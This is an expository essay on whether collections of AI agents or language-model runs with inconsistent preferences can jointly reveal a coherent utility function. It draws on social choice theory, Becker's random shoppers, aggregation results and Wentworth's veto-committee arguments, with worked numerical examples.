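# Whether groups of AI agents with inconsistent preferences reveal coherent utilities

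## What it means for choices to reveal a utility function

Economists describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. Economists can't observe these numbers directly, so they check whether any assignment of numbers is consistent with the agent's choices. If at least one is, the choices are coherent. Researchers have recently applied this test to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to AI agents, which are language models that plan and act on a user's behalf, for instance by shopping or bargaining. Single models often fail the test in some respect, but a group of them might still pass it. It is also an open question whether passing would benefit the group.

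### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which a particular agent ranks x above y. An agent who finds the two equally good is indifferent between them. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, and the same holds for "at least as good as".

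A utility function requires preferences to be complete, meaning any two options can be compared, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Both are required because numbers have both properties. For a finite list of options, they are also enough, since each option can be scored by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, tea scores 3, coffee 2 and water 1, so the preferred drink always has the higher score.

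Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would do equally well. Utility of this kind is ordinal: only the order of the numbers carries information, so it makes no sense to ask whether the step from coffee to tea is larger than the step from water to coffee. Cardinal utility gives differences a meaning, the way a thermometer does (43 °C is as much hotter than 41 °C as 29 °C is than 27 °C). To get it, economists usually offer lotteries. In the form that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives it, expected utility theory holds that an agent finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y exactly when

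$$\sum_{o} p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_{o} p_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

where o runs over the possible outcomes and p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X. Set tea at 1 and water at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a sure coffee and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of tea and a 30 percent chance of water, the formula fixes coffee at 0.7.

Representing choices by expected utility requires completeness and transitivity, but also independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged) and continuity (roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it determines the choice). An agent can therefore rank every lottery consistently and still violate expected utility. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) applied this stronger standard to language models that had to accept or decline contracts.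 It computed a cardinal utility function for each model from those decisions and the model's own estimates of its chances of success. All the functions were increasing and implied risk aversion, as is typical of people.

A utility function that gives every option the same number fits any record of choices, because an agent who is indifferent among all the options may pick any of them. A test of coherence therefore needs some reason to read a choice as a strict preference, such as a price the agent paid. Tests with budgets already provide such a reason, and they check the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

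### Cycles, gaps and noise

Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who in both cases takes the cup with less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. No numbers can represent this cycle of preferences, because the number for one lump would have to be greater than itself.

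A money pump is a series of trades that makes an agent with such a cycle of preferences lose money. In Gustafsson's example, which goes back to a 1955 paper, a dean offers a candidate three contracts: A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars; B, an associate professorship at 5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate prefers C to A for the pay, but also prefers B to C and A to B, because in each case the higher title means only a slightly lower salary. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean 20 dollars to swap it for C, another 20 to swap C for B, and another 20 to swap B for A. The candidate now holds the original contract, is 60 dollars poorer, and still prefers C to A, so the dean can repeat the trades.

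The argument works only if each swap is always worth some positive sum to the agent, whatever it has already paid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The agent must also be short-sighted. An agent that knows the whole series of offers can see that swapping C for B leads to paying for A again and ending with A minus 60 dollars, so it does better to stop at C, having paid 20 dollars once. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version of the argument, but constructs others that work against agents who look ahead. Even so, an agent with cyclic preferences loses money this way only if somebody finds the cycle and makes the offers in the right order.

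Preferences can also fail to fit a utility function by being incomplete, which means they have gaps. Someone choosing between an apple and an orange has a gap if they neither prefer one nor find them equally good. Bruising the apple slightly distinguishes a gap from indifference. An indifferent agent will now prefer the orange, while an agent with a gap will still have no preference. A utility function cannot reproduce the gap, because the orange would need the same number as both the sound apple and the bruised one, even though the sound apple is better than the bruised one.

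Whether gaps are irrational is disputed. An agent with this gap might swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for the bruised apple, ending with something worse than it started with. Its preferences don't require either swap, though, so an exploiter cannot count on a profit. One might also say that an agent who remembers the sound apple should refuse the bruised one. Gustafsson replies that the sound apple is by then a sunk cost, and that the mistake was the first swap. In tests of language models, forced-choice questions hide gaps altogether, because the model must pick one of two described outcomes whether or not there is a gap between them.

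Random variation in choices can also produce cycles. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) gives the example of a listener who likes Adele better than Beyoncé and Beyoncé better than Celine Dion. On average the listener also likes Adele better than Celine, but not decisively, and may pick Celine on another day. If each of the three choices goes to the better-liked singer 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, a single round of three questions produces a cycle with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent, even though the underlying ranking is transitive.

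Counting cycles does not distinguish an intransitive agent from a noisy one. Yu and colleagues found that 13 people with damage to a region at the front of the brain made cyclical choices more often than healthy people did, 9.9 percent against 5.7 percent. But when the researchers repeated ten pairs 15 times each, in three categories of goods, these patients' choices were consistent in all 39 tests with a model in which every choice follows some transitive ranking drawn at random. The model is restrictive, since only 5 percent of the possible patterns satisfy its constraints. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed data from the 2010 paper *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, in which an index had labelled 18 of 30 people intransitive. They found that models permitting intransitivity fitted seven people best and transitive models fitted 14, and they could not classify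 the other nine.

Brown and colleagues distinguish two ways for a transitive agent to be noisy. Its preferences may change from moment to moment while it chooses without error, or they may stay fixed while it makes errors less than half the time. In the second case, if the agent picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, it also picks x over z at least half the time.

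Economists often handle noise with a random utility model, which lets each option's utility vary from one choice to the next. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) writes this as U(x) = V + ε, where V is systematic and ε is random. Many tests on language models fit a Thurstonian model, in which the utilities are normally distributed. Language models suit this approach because they assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proves that the resulting choice rule has an exact random utility representation. For a single menu of options this result is weak, because V can be set to the logarithm of each option's probability. Coherence also requires the same V to account for choices when the options appear in other menus.

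### What a fitted utility describes

Stated preference is what an agent says it prefers when asked, and revealed preference is what its choices imply. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. The distinction is clear enough for people, since one can ask shoppers about organic milk and then check what they buy. With language models both the answer and the choice are text, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) counts a model's general principles as stated preferences and its decisions in concrete scenarios as revealed ones. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a decision about an imaginary trolley is still hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. This standard is stricter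 because the choice at least determines what the model does next.

Even a choice with consequences reveals little about the mechanism behind it. A program that always takes the option whose name comes first in the alphabet makes complete and transitive choices, and a utility function that ranks earlier names higher predicts all of them, yet the program does not evaluate the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly holds that machines can be said to have preferences only in the sense of preferences reconstructed from choice, with no claim about states of mind.

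Showing that something inside a model tracks the fitted utility requires separate evidence. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted utilities to the task choices of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and found a direction in the models' internal activations that predicted those utilities on new tasks. Pushing the activations along that direction changed what the models chose. This intervention is stronger evidence than the prediction, because a direction could correlate with the utilities without influencing the choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test, rather than assume, that the same utilities also govern behaviour outside the choice task.

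### What counts as a collection of agents

When researchers write about many AI agents, they may mean many runs of one model. Wang and colleagues offered each model the same choice between a shorter and a longer task 30 times, at a setting that lets the answers differ. All the runs share one set of weights, so disagreement among them is noise in a single chooser's answers. Some of this noise came from the order in which the prompt listed the two options, which had a large effect in several models that the researchers had to subtract.

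A group may also mean several different models whose choices an analyst pools, treating them as the choices of one agent. Wang and colleagues also report pooled scores for their 20 models. The more the models agree, the better a pooled score describes them. The models ranked types of question similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. They agreed less on occupational tasks, where the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6 and a few pairs showed no agreement or slight opposition. A pooled ranking of occupations may therefore not closely resemble any single model's ranking.

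Agents that trade or negotiate with one another form another kind of collection, in which the outcome results from each agent's own moves and nobody chooses for the group. Their preferences are harder to infer because each move also depends on the agent's guess about the other side and on the rules of the game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer; after a rejection, both get nothing. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews studies in which language models, like people, tend to reject low offers unless told to act as pure maximizers. A rejection looks irrational only if we assume that the responder cares about nothing but money. An agent that prefers no money to an unfair split can still have a coherent utility function.

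### Coherent agents, inefficient outcomes

Economists use other measures to judge outcomes. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This test requires only each person's own ranking of outcomes. Allocative efficiency, the usual measure in market experiments, is the gains from trade that a market realizes as a share of the largest gains possible. Calculating it requires reservation prices, which are the most each buyer will pay for a good and the least each seller will accept. If a seller would accept 4 dollars for an item and two buyers would pay 10 and 6, the largest possible gain is 6 dollars. Selling to the second buyer gains only 2 dollars, so allocative efficiency is 33 percent.

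Neither metric measures coherence, as a simple trade shows. Ana has a lamp and Ben has a chair. Each values their own item at $1 and the other's at $3, and each must decide whether to ship their item without knowing the other's decision.

| | Ben ships | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ana ships | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0, Ben 4 |
| Ana keeps | Ana 4, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

Ana is a dollar better off keeping the lamp whatever Ben does, and Ben is a dollar better off keeping the chair whatever Ana does. So both keep what they have, and each ends up with an item worth 1 dollar to them when trading would have given them one worth 3. The outcome is not Pareto efficient, and its allocative efficiency is zero because the pair realize none of the 4 dollars they could have gained by trading. Yet both have complete and transitive preferences and follow them without error.

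This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the problem comes from the rules of the exchange. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that software agents may be able to play by different rules. If each agent can read the other's source code and base its move on what it reads, cooperation can be an equilibrium even when they meet only once.

In their survey, Hadfield and Koh also explain why economists should want to know how coherent AI agents are. The classical theorems that connect markets with welfare assume rational participants, and under their conditions the outcome of a competitive market is Pareto efficient. Some experiments find that language models behave as if they maximized expected utility, but Hadfield and Koh do not extend the theorems to AI agents, chiefly because there is "simply insufficient evidence on AI behavior".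 They note that other work disputes that the models have stable preferences at all, and that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Since they wrote this in December 2025, studies such as that of Wang and colleagues have added a good deal of evidence on single models. But Hadfield and Koh also worried that small differences between AI agents and people can grow large once many agents respond to one another, and they noted that few tests measured how agents perform in such settings.

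An AI agent that shops for a person will sometimes misjudge what the person wants. Hadfield and Koh argue that these mistakes do not change market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes average zero and are independent of one another. Mistakes by copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, because the copies tend to err in the same direction. As early evidence of this, Reusens and colleagues cite findings that AI shopping agents can concentrate demand on a few products and that an update to the underlying model can shift market shares substantially.

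## Theory of pooled choices, and how a group can be more or less coherent than its members

Pooling choices from many runs, models or agents can create or destroy coherence. Agents who each rank the options consistently can produce a cycle when they vote, and shoppers who choose their purchases at random can have average purchases that a utility function fits exactly.

### Majorities that go in circles

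Suppose three agents rank three options from best to worst. The first ranks them A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B. If they vote on one pair at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, because only the second agent prefers B. B beats C with only the third agent against, and C beats A with only the first against. Each agent's preferences are complete and transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function represents the majority's choices.

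If each of the three agents drew one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 percent, would produce a cycle. A transitive ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so when every member's ranking is transitive, the shares of votes for A over B, B over C and C over A cannot add up to more than 2. The three agents' actual rankings reach this limit, with two thirds of the votes on each pair. If a group's shares add up to more than 2, at least one member must have voted in a cycle.

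Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. His theorem covers any rule that turns every possible combination of a finite group's rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking of three or more options. If such a rule ranks x above y whenever every member does, and its ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank those two, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that one member's strict preferences always become the group's.

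Arrow's theorem rules out an all-purpose method of building a group ranking from the members' pairwise comparisons. A group can still be coherent, and an analyst can escape the theorem by dropping one of its conditions. For instance, the analyst could give each option 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, then rank the options by their totals. Totals are numbers, so the ranking is always transitive. With our three agents, all three options tie at 3 points. But if the second agent's ranking changes from B-C-A to B-A-C, A rises to 4 points and moves ahead of B, although no agent has changed how it ranks A against B.

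Restricting the rankings also works. Kirman (1992) recalls in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that Arrow's result no longer holds if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. People choosing a room temperature might have such preferences. The three agents' preferences are not single-peaked, because each option is somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle option last.

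Fitting a model to the pooled votes can hide the cycle. A standard Thurstonian model would give A, B and C the same utility and predict an even split on every pair, although every vote went two to one. The fitted utilities would be transitive, so the cycle would show up only in the prediction errors.

### Random shoppers with an orderly average

The classic argument that a group can be more coherent than its members comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish translation of a 1962 article, he imagined impulsive households that consult no preferences. Each picks a point on its budget line (the bundles that use up its income) as if by rolling a many-sided die. One household's purchases are unpredictable, but the average across many independent households lies almost exactly at the midpoint of the line, which moves in an orderly way when prices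 change.

In a numerical example, every shopper has an income of 12 to spend on two goods, x and y. In the first week x costs 1 and y costs 2, so the budget line runs from 12 units of x and none of y, written (12, 0), to (0, 6). In the second week the prices are swapped, and the line runs from (6, 0) to (0, 12). Each week, every shopper picks a point on the line at random, with all points equally likely.

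A shopper's two choices contradict each other if each bundle was affordable when the shopper chose the other. At the second week's prices, a first-week bundle costs 2x + y. Because the bundle lies on the first week's budget line, y equals 6 − x/2, so the cost is 6 + 1.5x, which is within the budget of 12 only if x is at most 4. In the first week x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, so this happens a third of the time. By the same reasoning, the second week's bundle was affordable in the first week a third of the time. The two choices are independent, so each shopper contradicts themselves with probability 1/9, or about 11 percent. For example, a shopper who buys (2, 5) and then (5, 2) contradicts themselves, because each bundle would have cost only 9 in the week they bought the other.

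The averages for a large group are (6, 3) in the first week and (3, 6) in the second. Someone who maximizes u = xy spends half of their income on each good, and therefore buys exactly these bundles. By themselves the two averages are weak evidence for this utility function, since many others would fit them as well. But the match holds at all prices. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. If a shopper with income I spends a random share α on x, and α has mean ā, average purchases are

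$$\bar{x} = \frac{\bar{\alpha} I}{p_x}, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{(1-\bar{\alpha}) I}{p_y}$$

which are the purchases of someone who maximizes x^ā · y^(1−ā), a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas. In Becker's case ā is one half, and the formula ranks bundles in the same order as xy. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, but Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, adds the condition that it must stay the same when prices and incomes change.

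For the two weeks above, the chance that the average choices contradict each other falls from 11 percent for one shopper to 4.9 percent for two, 2.8 percent for three and about 0.1 percent for ten. Small price changes are harder to detect and require larger groups to produce consistent averages. In one of Peck's spreadsheet simulations, which had three sets of prices and incomes, the averages of ten random shoppers were contradictory, but those of 50 were not.

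The utility function u = xy describes how average purchases respond to prices and incomes, which may be enough to predict total sales. It does not describe any individual shopper. None of them prefers (6, 3) to (2, 5), and the function does not help predict what a particular shopper will buy next. Judging by the average bundle also overstates how well the shopping goes. Suppose each shopper is buying for a person who does value bundles at xy. The average bundle scores 18, the best possible, but the bundles people receive score only 12 on average, because many are lopsided.

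Becker concluded that a "representative" household would act rationally even if no real one did, and compared this to a large body that moves smoothly although its molecules move erratically. He also pointed out that falling demand at higher prices, the standard evidence that consumers are rational, is equally consistent with irrational consumers. Some economists nevertheless used his model to defend rational choice theory, on the grounds that consumers behave "as if" they were rational. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* judges this defence weak and surveys six experiments that used Becker's random shopper as the rival hypothesis. According to Econlib, Israel Kirzner raised another objection in 1962, that not everybody can take prices as given, so at least some people must act purposefully for a market to reach equilibrium. Random shopping can produce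 an orderly response to prices, but it doesn't explain where the prices come from.

### When a group has a representative agent

A representative agent is a single imagined utility maximizer whose choices would match those of a whole group. The strictest version requires total demand to depend only on prices and total income, no matter who holds the money. W. M. Gorman found the condition for this in the 1950s. Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, a set of lecture slides, writes it as

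$$v_i(p, w_i) = a_i(p) + b(p)\,w_i$$

where v_i is the highest utility that agent i can reach at prices p with income w_i. The function a may differ from agent to agent, but b must be the same for everyone. In effect, an extra dollar has to buy the same additional goods whoever receives it.

This condition is easy to break. Suppose one shopper always spends three quarters of their income on x and the rest on y, while another always spends only one quarter on x. If both goods cost 1 dollar and each shopper has 12 dollars, together they buy 12 units of each good. If 4 dollars move from the second shopper to the first, they buy 14 of x and 10 of y. Prices and total income have not changed, so Gorman's representative would have no reason to change its purchases.

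The prospects improve if each agent's income is fixed. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, study agents with homothetic preferences, which means that an agent whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything. Any such group has an aggregate consumer, though its preferences depend on how income is divided among the agents. We can find these preferences by taking the logarithm of what each agent must spend to reach a given level of utility, as a function of prices, and averaging across agents, weighted by their shares of total income. The two shoppers just described have Cobb-Douglas preferences, and with equal incomes their aggregate consumer spends half on each good and so maximizes xy, the same utility function that fits Becker's random shoppers. We therefore cannot tell from total purchases whether the members have strong and opposite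 tastes or no tastes at all.

Without homothetic preferences, even fixed incomes may not be enough to make a group's pooled choices coherent. Suppose two purposeful shoppers replace the random ones in the two-week shopping example. The first wants six units of y before anything else and spends the rest on x. The second wants six units of x first and spends the rest on y.

| | Week 1 (x costs 1, y costs 2) | Week 2 (x costs 2, y costs 1) |
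|---|---|---|
| First shopper | (0, 6) | (3, 6) |
| Second shopper | (6, 3) | (6, 0) |
| Average | (3, 4.5) | (4.5, 3) |

Both shoppers are coherent. The first, for instance, maximizes x plus three times y, where units of y beyond the sixth add nothing. But each average bundle would have cost only 10.5 of the 12 budgeted in the other week. The averages therefore amount to choosing (3, 4.5) over (4.5, 3) and then doing the reverse, which no utility function that always favours having more can explain.

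In markets where people trade what they own, incomes are rarely fixed, because a price change makes some people richer and others poorer. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that individual rationality places almost no restriction on total demand in these markets. They studied excess demand, the amount of each good that people want to hold minus the amount they already have. As Kirman explains, only three properties carry over from the individual to the total. Excess demand changes without jumps as prices change; its total value is zero, since people pay for what they buy with what they sell; and only relative prices matter. Debreu proved that any function with these three properties is the total excess demand of some group of textbook consumers, at all prices above a floor that can be as low as one likes. An earlier paper by Sonnenschein, *Market Excess Demand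 Functions* (1972), showed that the excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial over some range of prices.

Kirman reports that he and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that such results still hold when everyone has the same preferences and nearly the same income. The proof excludes only exactly equal incomes, which would make the agents identical. Many copies of one AI model may therefore not add up to a larger version of the model, because copies with the same preferences can still produce erratic total demand if their users have different amounts of money.

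Diverse preferences can sometimes make a group's choices coherent when similar preferences do not. Kirman describes a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which sufficiently spread-out preferences make total demand well behaved, even if the individuals only stay within their budgets. In the limit, Grandmont's procedure yields a representative with Cobb-Douglas preferences, but in Kirman's view this representative does not meaningfully represent the individuals. Becker's shoppers are a simple case of the same effect.

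A representative agent may also have a different kind of utility function from the members. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) consider people who share a payoff and who each have constant relative risk aversion, meaning their attitude to gambling a given percentage of the payoff does not depend on its size. If two such people have coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, the equally weighted sum of their utilities has a coefficient of 0.5 when the payoff is 1, but only 0.24 when it is 100. Jackson and Yariv prove that when each person has their own payoff, a representative of the members' own type exists only if utility is linear in the payoff. According to *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences*, an economy made up entirely of risk seekers can even be risk averse in aggregate.

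The representative's utility is also not a safe measure of the group's welfare. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, shows that a representative consumer may prefer situation A to B when all the actual consumers prefer B to A. This cannot happen in the few markets where a planner always divides income to maximize some measure of social welfare that rises with each person's utility, because the representative's preferences are then the planner's.

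### Adding up utilities

Arrow's conditions ignore how strongly the members prefer one option to another. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 uses that information, which expected utility theory obtains from choices between lotteries. As Danan (2022) states it in *Partial Utilitarianism*, if the alternatives are risky, and both the individuals and society conform to expected utility theory, the only social criteria that satisfy the Pareto principle are weighted sums of the individuals' utilities:

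$$U(x) = \sum_i \theta_i\, u_i(x)$$

Here the Pareto principle means that if every individual finds x at least as good as y, society must too. The individuals must also agree on the probabilities in each lottery and have complete preferences.

Suppose the first of the three agents who produced the majority cycle values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. The second values B at 1, C at 0.2 and A at 0, and the third values C at 1, A at 0.3 and B at 0. With equal weights, the totals are 1.3 for A, 1.9 for B and 1.2 for C, so B comes first and there is no cycle. If the third agent counts double, C wins with 2.2. The right weights can't be determined from the agents' choices, because doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its preferences.

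Harsanyi's theorem assumes that society's preferences are coherent and derives the form that the group's utility must then take. It is sometimes taken as a reason to expect that a group of expected-utility maximizers will itself behave like one, but it leaves open whether any actual group has a coherent utility. Ana and Ben, for example, ended up with a total of 2 dollars in the lamp and chair case when 6 were available.

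Danan proves that if members' preferences may be incomplete, no method of combining them can give society complete preferences that satisfy independence and also meet a version of Arrow's condition, under which society's ranking of two options depends only on the members' utilities for those two. The proof also assumes a weak form of the Pareto principle and excludes a society that is indifferent to everything. Danan considers two alternatives. Society can accept incomplete preferences of its own and rank x above y only when every weighted sum in a range agrees. Or it can give up independence and keep a complete ranking by judging every option by its least favourable weighted sum.

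### When errors cancel

Pooling works best when the members share one ranking and differ only by chance. The music listener who chose the better-liked of two singers 70 percent of the time produced a cycle in 21 percent of single rounds. If the listener answers each question 11 times and the majority answer counts, the chance of a cycle falls to 7 percent, and with 101 answers it is practically zero. This requires that the answers be independent and that the listener be more likely to choose the preferred singer in every pair.

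A shared bias can break the second condition. Suppose the listener prefers Adele to Celine Dion, but something about that question, such as the order of the names, makes Celine the answer 60 percent of the time. The other two pairs are as before. A single round now produces a cycle with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 33 percent. As we pool more answers to each question, the probability of a cycle approaches 100 percent. The pooled choices are much less coherent than a single round because averaging removes the noise but not the bias.

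Hadfield and Koh say that mistakes leave market prices unchanged when buyers are small and their errors are independent and average zero. A large crowd of Becker's shoppers meets these conditions if each is buying for a person who values bundles at xy. At every price, the shoppers buy on average what these people would have bought for themselves, so prices are unaffected. But the people get bundles worth 12 on average when they could have had 18. Hadfield and Koh treat this loss as a distortion separate from any effect on prices.

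Without independence, adding shoppers soon stops helping. If the errors of any two shoppers have correlation ρ, and one shopper's purchases have variance σ², the average of n shoppers has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

When ρ is 0.25, the average choice of a million shoppers is no steadier than that of four independent shoppers. If ρ is 1, which could happen if every shopper were a copy of one program using the same random numbers, they all buy the same bundle. Their average choices are then inconsistent with probability 1/9, regardless of the number of shoppers.

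A bias that every shopper has in the same direction remains after averaging, even if the rest of their errors are independent. Its effect on coherence depends on whether it changes with prices. Suppose first that the shoppers spend three quarters of their income on x on average, perhaps because a marketplace has steered them towards it. The averages are then (9, 1.5) in the first week and (4.5, 3) in the second. These fit the utility function x³y perfectly, so a test of coherence would not detect the bias, even though this utility function describes the steering. In a market with equal fixed supplies of the two goods, x would cost three times as much as y, although the people the shoppers buy for would have valued both equally.

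Now suppose shoppers are biased towards whichever good is more expensive, perhaps because they take a high price as a sign of quality. Each week, every shopper tosses a coin and spends everything on the more expensive good if it lands heads, or half on each good if it lands tails. A shopper's two choices contradict each other only if both tosses land heads, which has a probability of one in four. A large group's average purchases in the two weeks are (3, 4.5) and (4.5, 3), the same contradictory pair that the two purposeful shoppers produced. So three quarters of the shoppers look coherent over the two weeks, but the group almost certainly does not. Any large group that spends, on average, more than two thirds of its income on the more expensive good will almost certainly look incoherent too.

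## Theory of markets and committees that have no single utility function

A group can also decide by unanimous consent. Markets partly work this way, since nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off. Under this rule, a group of coherent agents can be immune to money pumps and still have no utility function. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have debated whether such a group can stay that way, or whether a group that is good enough at protecting its interests ends up acting as one utility maximizer.

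### Committees in which everyone has a veto

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagined a committee that has a pizza and swaps it for another only if no member objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. But it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

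Nobody can pump money out of this committee, because every trade it accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off. If a series of these trades led back to the first pizza, some member would have to be better off with the same pizza, which is impossible. The committee's preferences therefore contain no cycle, though they are incomplete.

We can still number the pizzas so that every accepted trade leads to a higher number, for instance cheese 1, pepperoni 2, mushroom 3 and both toppings 4. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. The committee never prefers a pizza with a lower number, but it doesn't always prefer the one with a higher number. It has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, so swapping their numbers would work just as well.

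With only four pizzas, an ordinary utility function almost works too. We could give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility and assume that the committee doesn't swap equally good pizzas. A fifth pizza with extra pepperoni rules this out, much as the bruised apple did. The committee prefers it to ordinary pepperoni, but won't swap between it and mushroom in either direction.

Wentworth claims more broadly that a committee with vetoes can reproduce any finite set of preferences that has no cycles. One way is to list every complete ranking consistent with the known preferences and appoint a member to defend each. The members then all approve any trade that the known preferences favor. If those preferences don't rank two options, some members prefer one and some the other, so someone vetoes a swap in either direction. Far fewer members are usually enough. The smallest number that works is called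 the order dimension of the preferences, which is 1 for an agent with a complete ranking and 2 for the pizza committee. It depends on the committee's choices and may differ from its number of members. For example, it is also 1 for ten members who share the same complete ranking.

### Path dependence and the distribution of wealth

A group's choices may also depend on how it reached its present position. Wentworth describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The contradiction disappears if we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller cannot move directly between these states, so the preferences have a gap there, and a committee with vetoes can represent such preferences.

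Outsiders usually don't see the part of a market's state that consists of who owns what. Suppose one trader keeps all their wealth in gold, while another always keeps half in gold and half in silver. Each has 12 dollars, and a unit of either metal costs 1 dollar, so together they have 75 percent of their wealth in gold. The price of gold then rises to 4 dollars. The second trader's six units of each metal are now worth 30 dollars, so this trader sells 2.25 units of gold for 9 of silver to restore the even split. When gold falls back to 1 dollar, the second trader has 18.75 dollars and the first still has 12.

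Prices are back where they started, but the pair now keep about 70 percent of their wealth in gold, because the trader who likes silver has more of the wealth. If the first trader had the 18.75 dollars and the second had the 12, they would keep about 80 percent in gold. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so no single utility function over the pair's total holdings can explain the difference. Gorman's condition fails here too, but this time the traders' own past trades redistribute the wealth. Someone testing the pair using only prices and total purchases could therefore mistake path dependence for incoherence.

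Wentworth concluded that markets are efficient, meaning that nobody can exploit them, even though they are not utility maximizers. He also concluded that a committee is often a better model than a single agent. His argument covers choices without uncertainty, and he left its extension to committees of expected utility maximizers as a conjecture.

### A contract that fills the gaps

A group that never loses money may still miss chances to gain it. Suppose somebody offers Ana and Ben a deal that costs Ana 1 dollar and pays Ben 3, and Ana vetoes it. The next offer costs Ben 1 dollar and pays Ana 3, and Ben vetoes that. If they had accepted both, each would be 2 dollars richer.

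Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected that capable agents would not accept such losses and would instead make contracts with one another until the market as a whole acted as a utility maximizer. Wentworth changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument with a new pizza example. John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

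| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

From time to time somebody offers John and David a random pizza in exchange for the one they have, and they accept if both prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John prefers either of these to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to either, so one of them vetoes any trade between anchovy and the other two. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which no utility function allows because the group prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when, as here, a group has no preference between one option and either of two others, but does rank those two.

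Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. This gives the pair a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. They can also move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

David might lose from this contract if it makes anchovy rarer. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. When they sign, John and David draw lots to decide whether each of them really gives up the veto, and they set the chances so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. Their chances of ending with each pizza, in percent, are then:

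| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.8 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 48.8 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0.8 | 5.6 | 29.6 | 15.2 | 48.8 |
| John gives up his, David does so with probability 7/9 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 16.8 | 48.8 |

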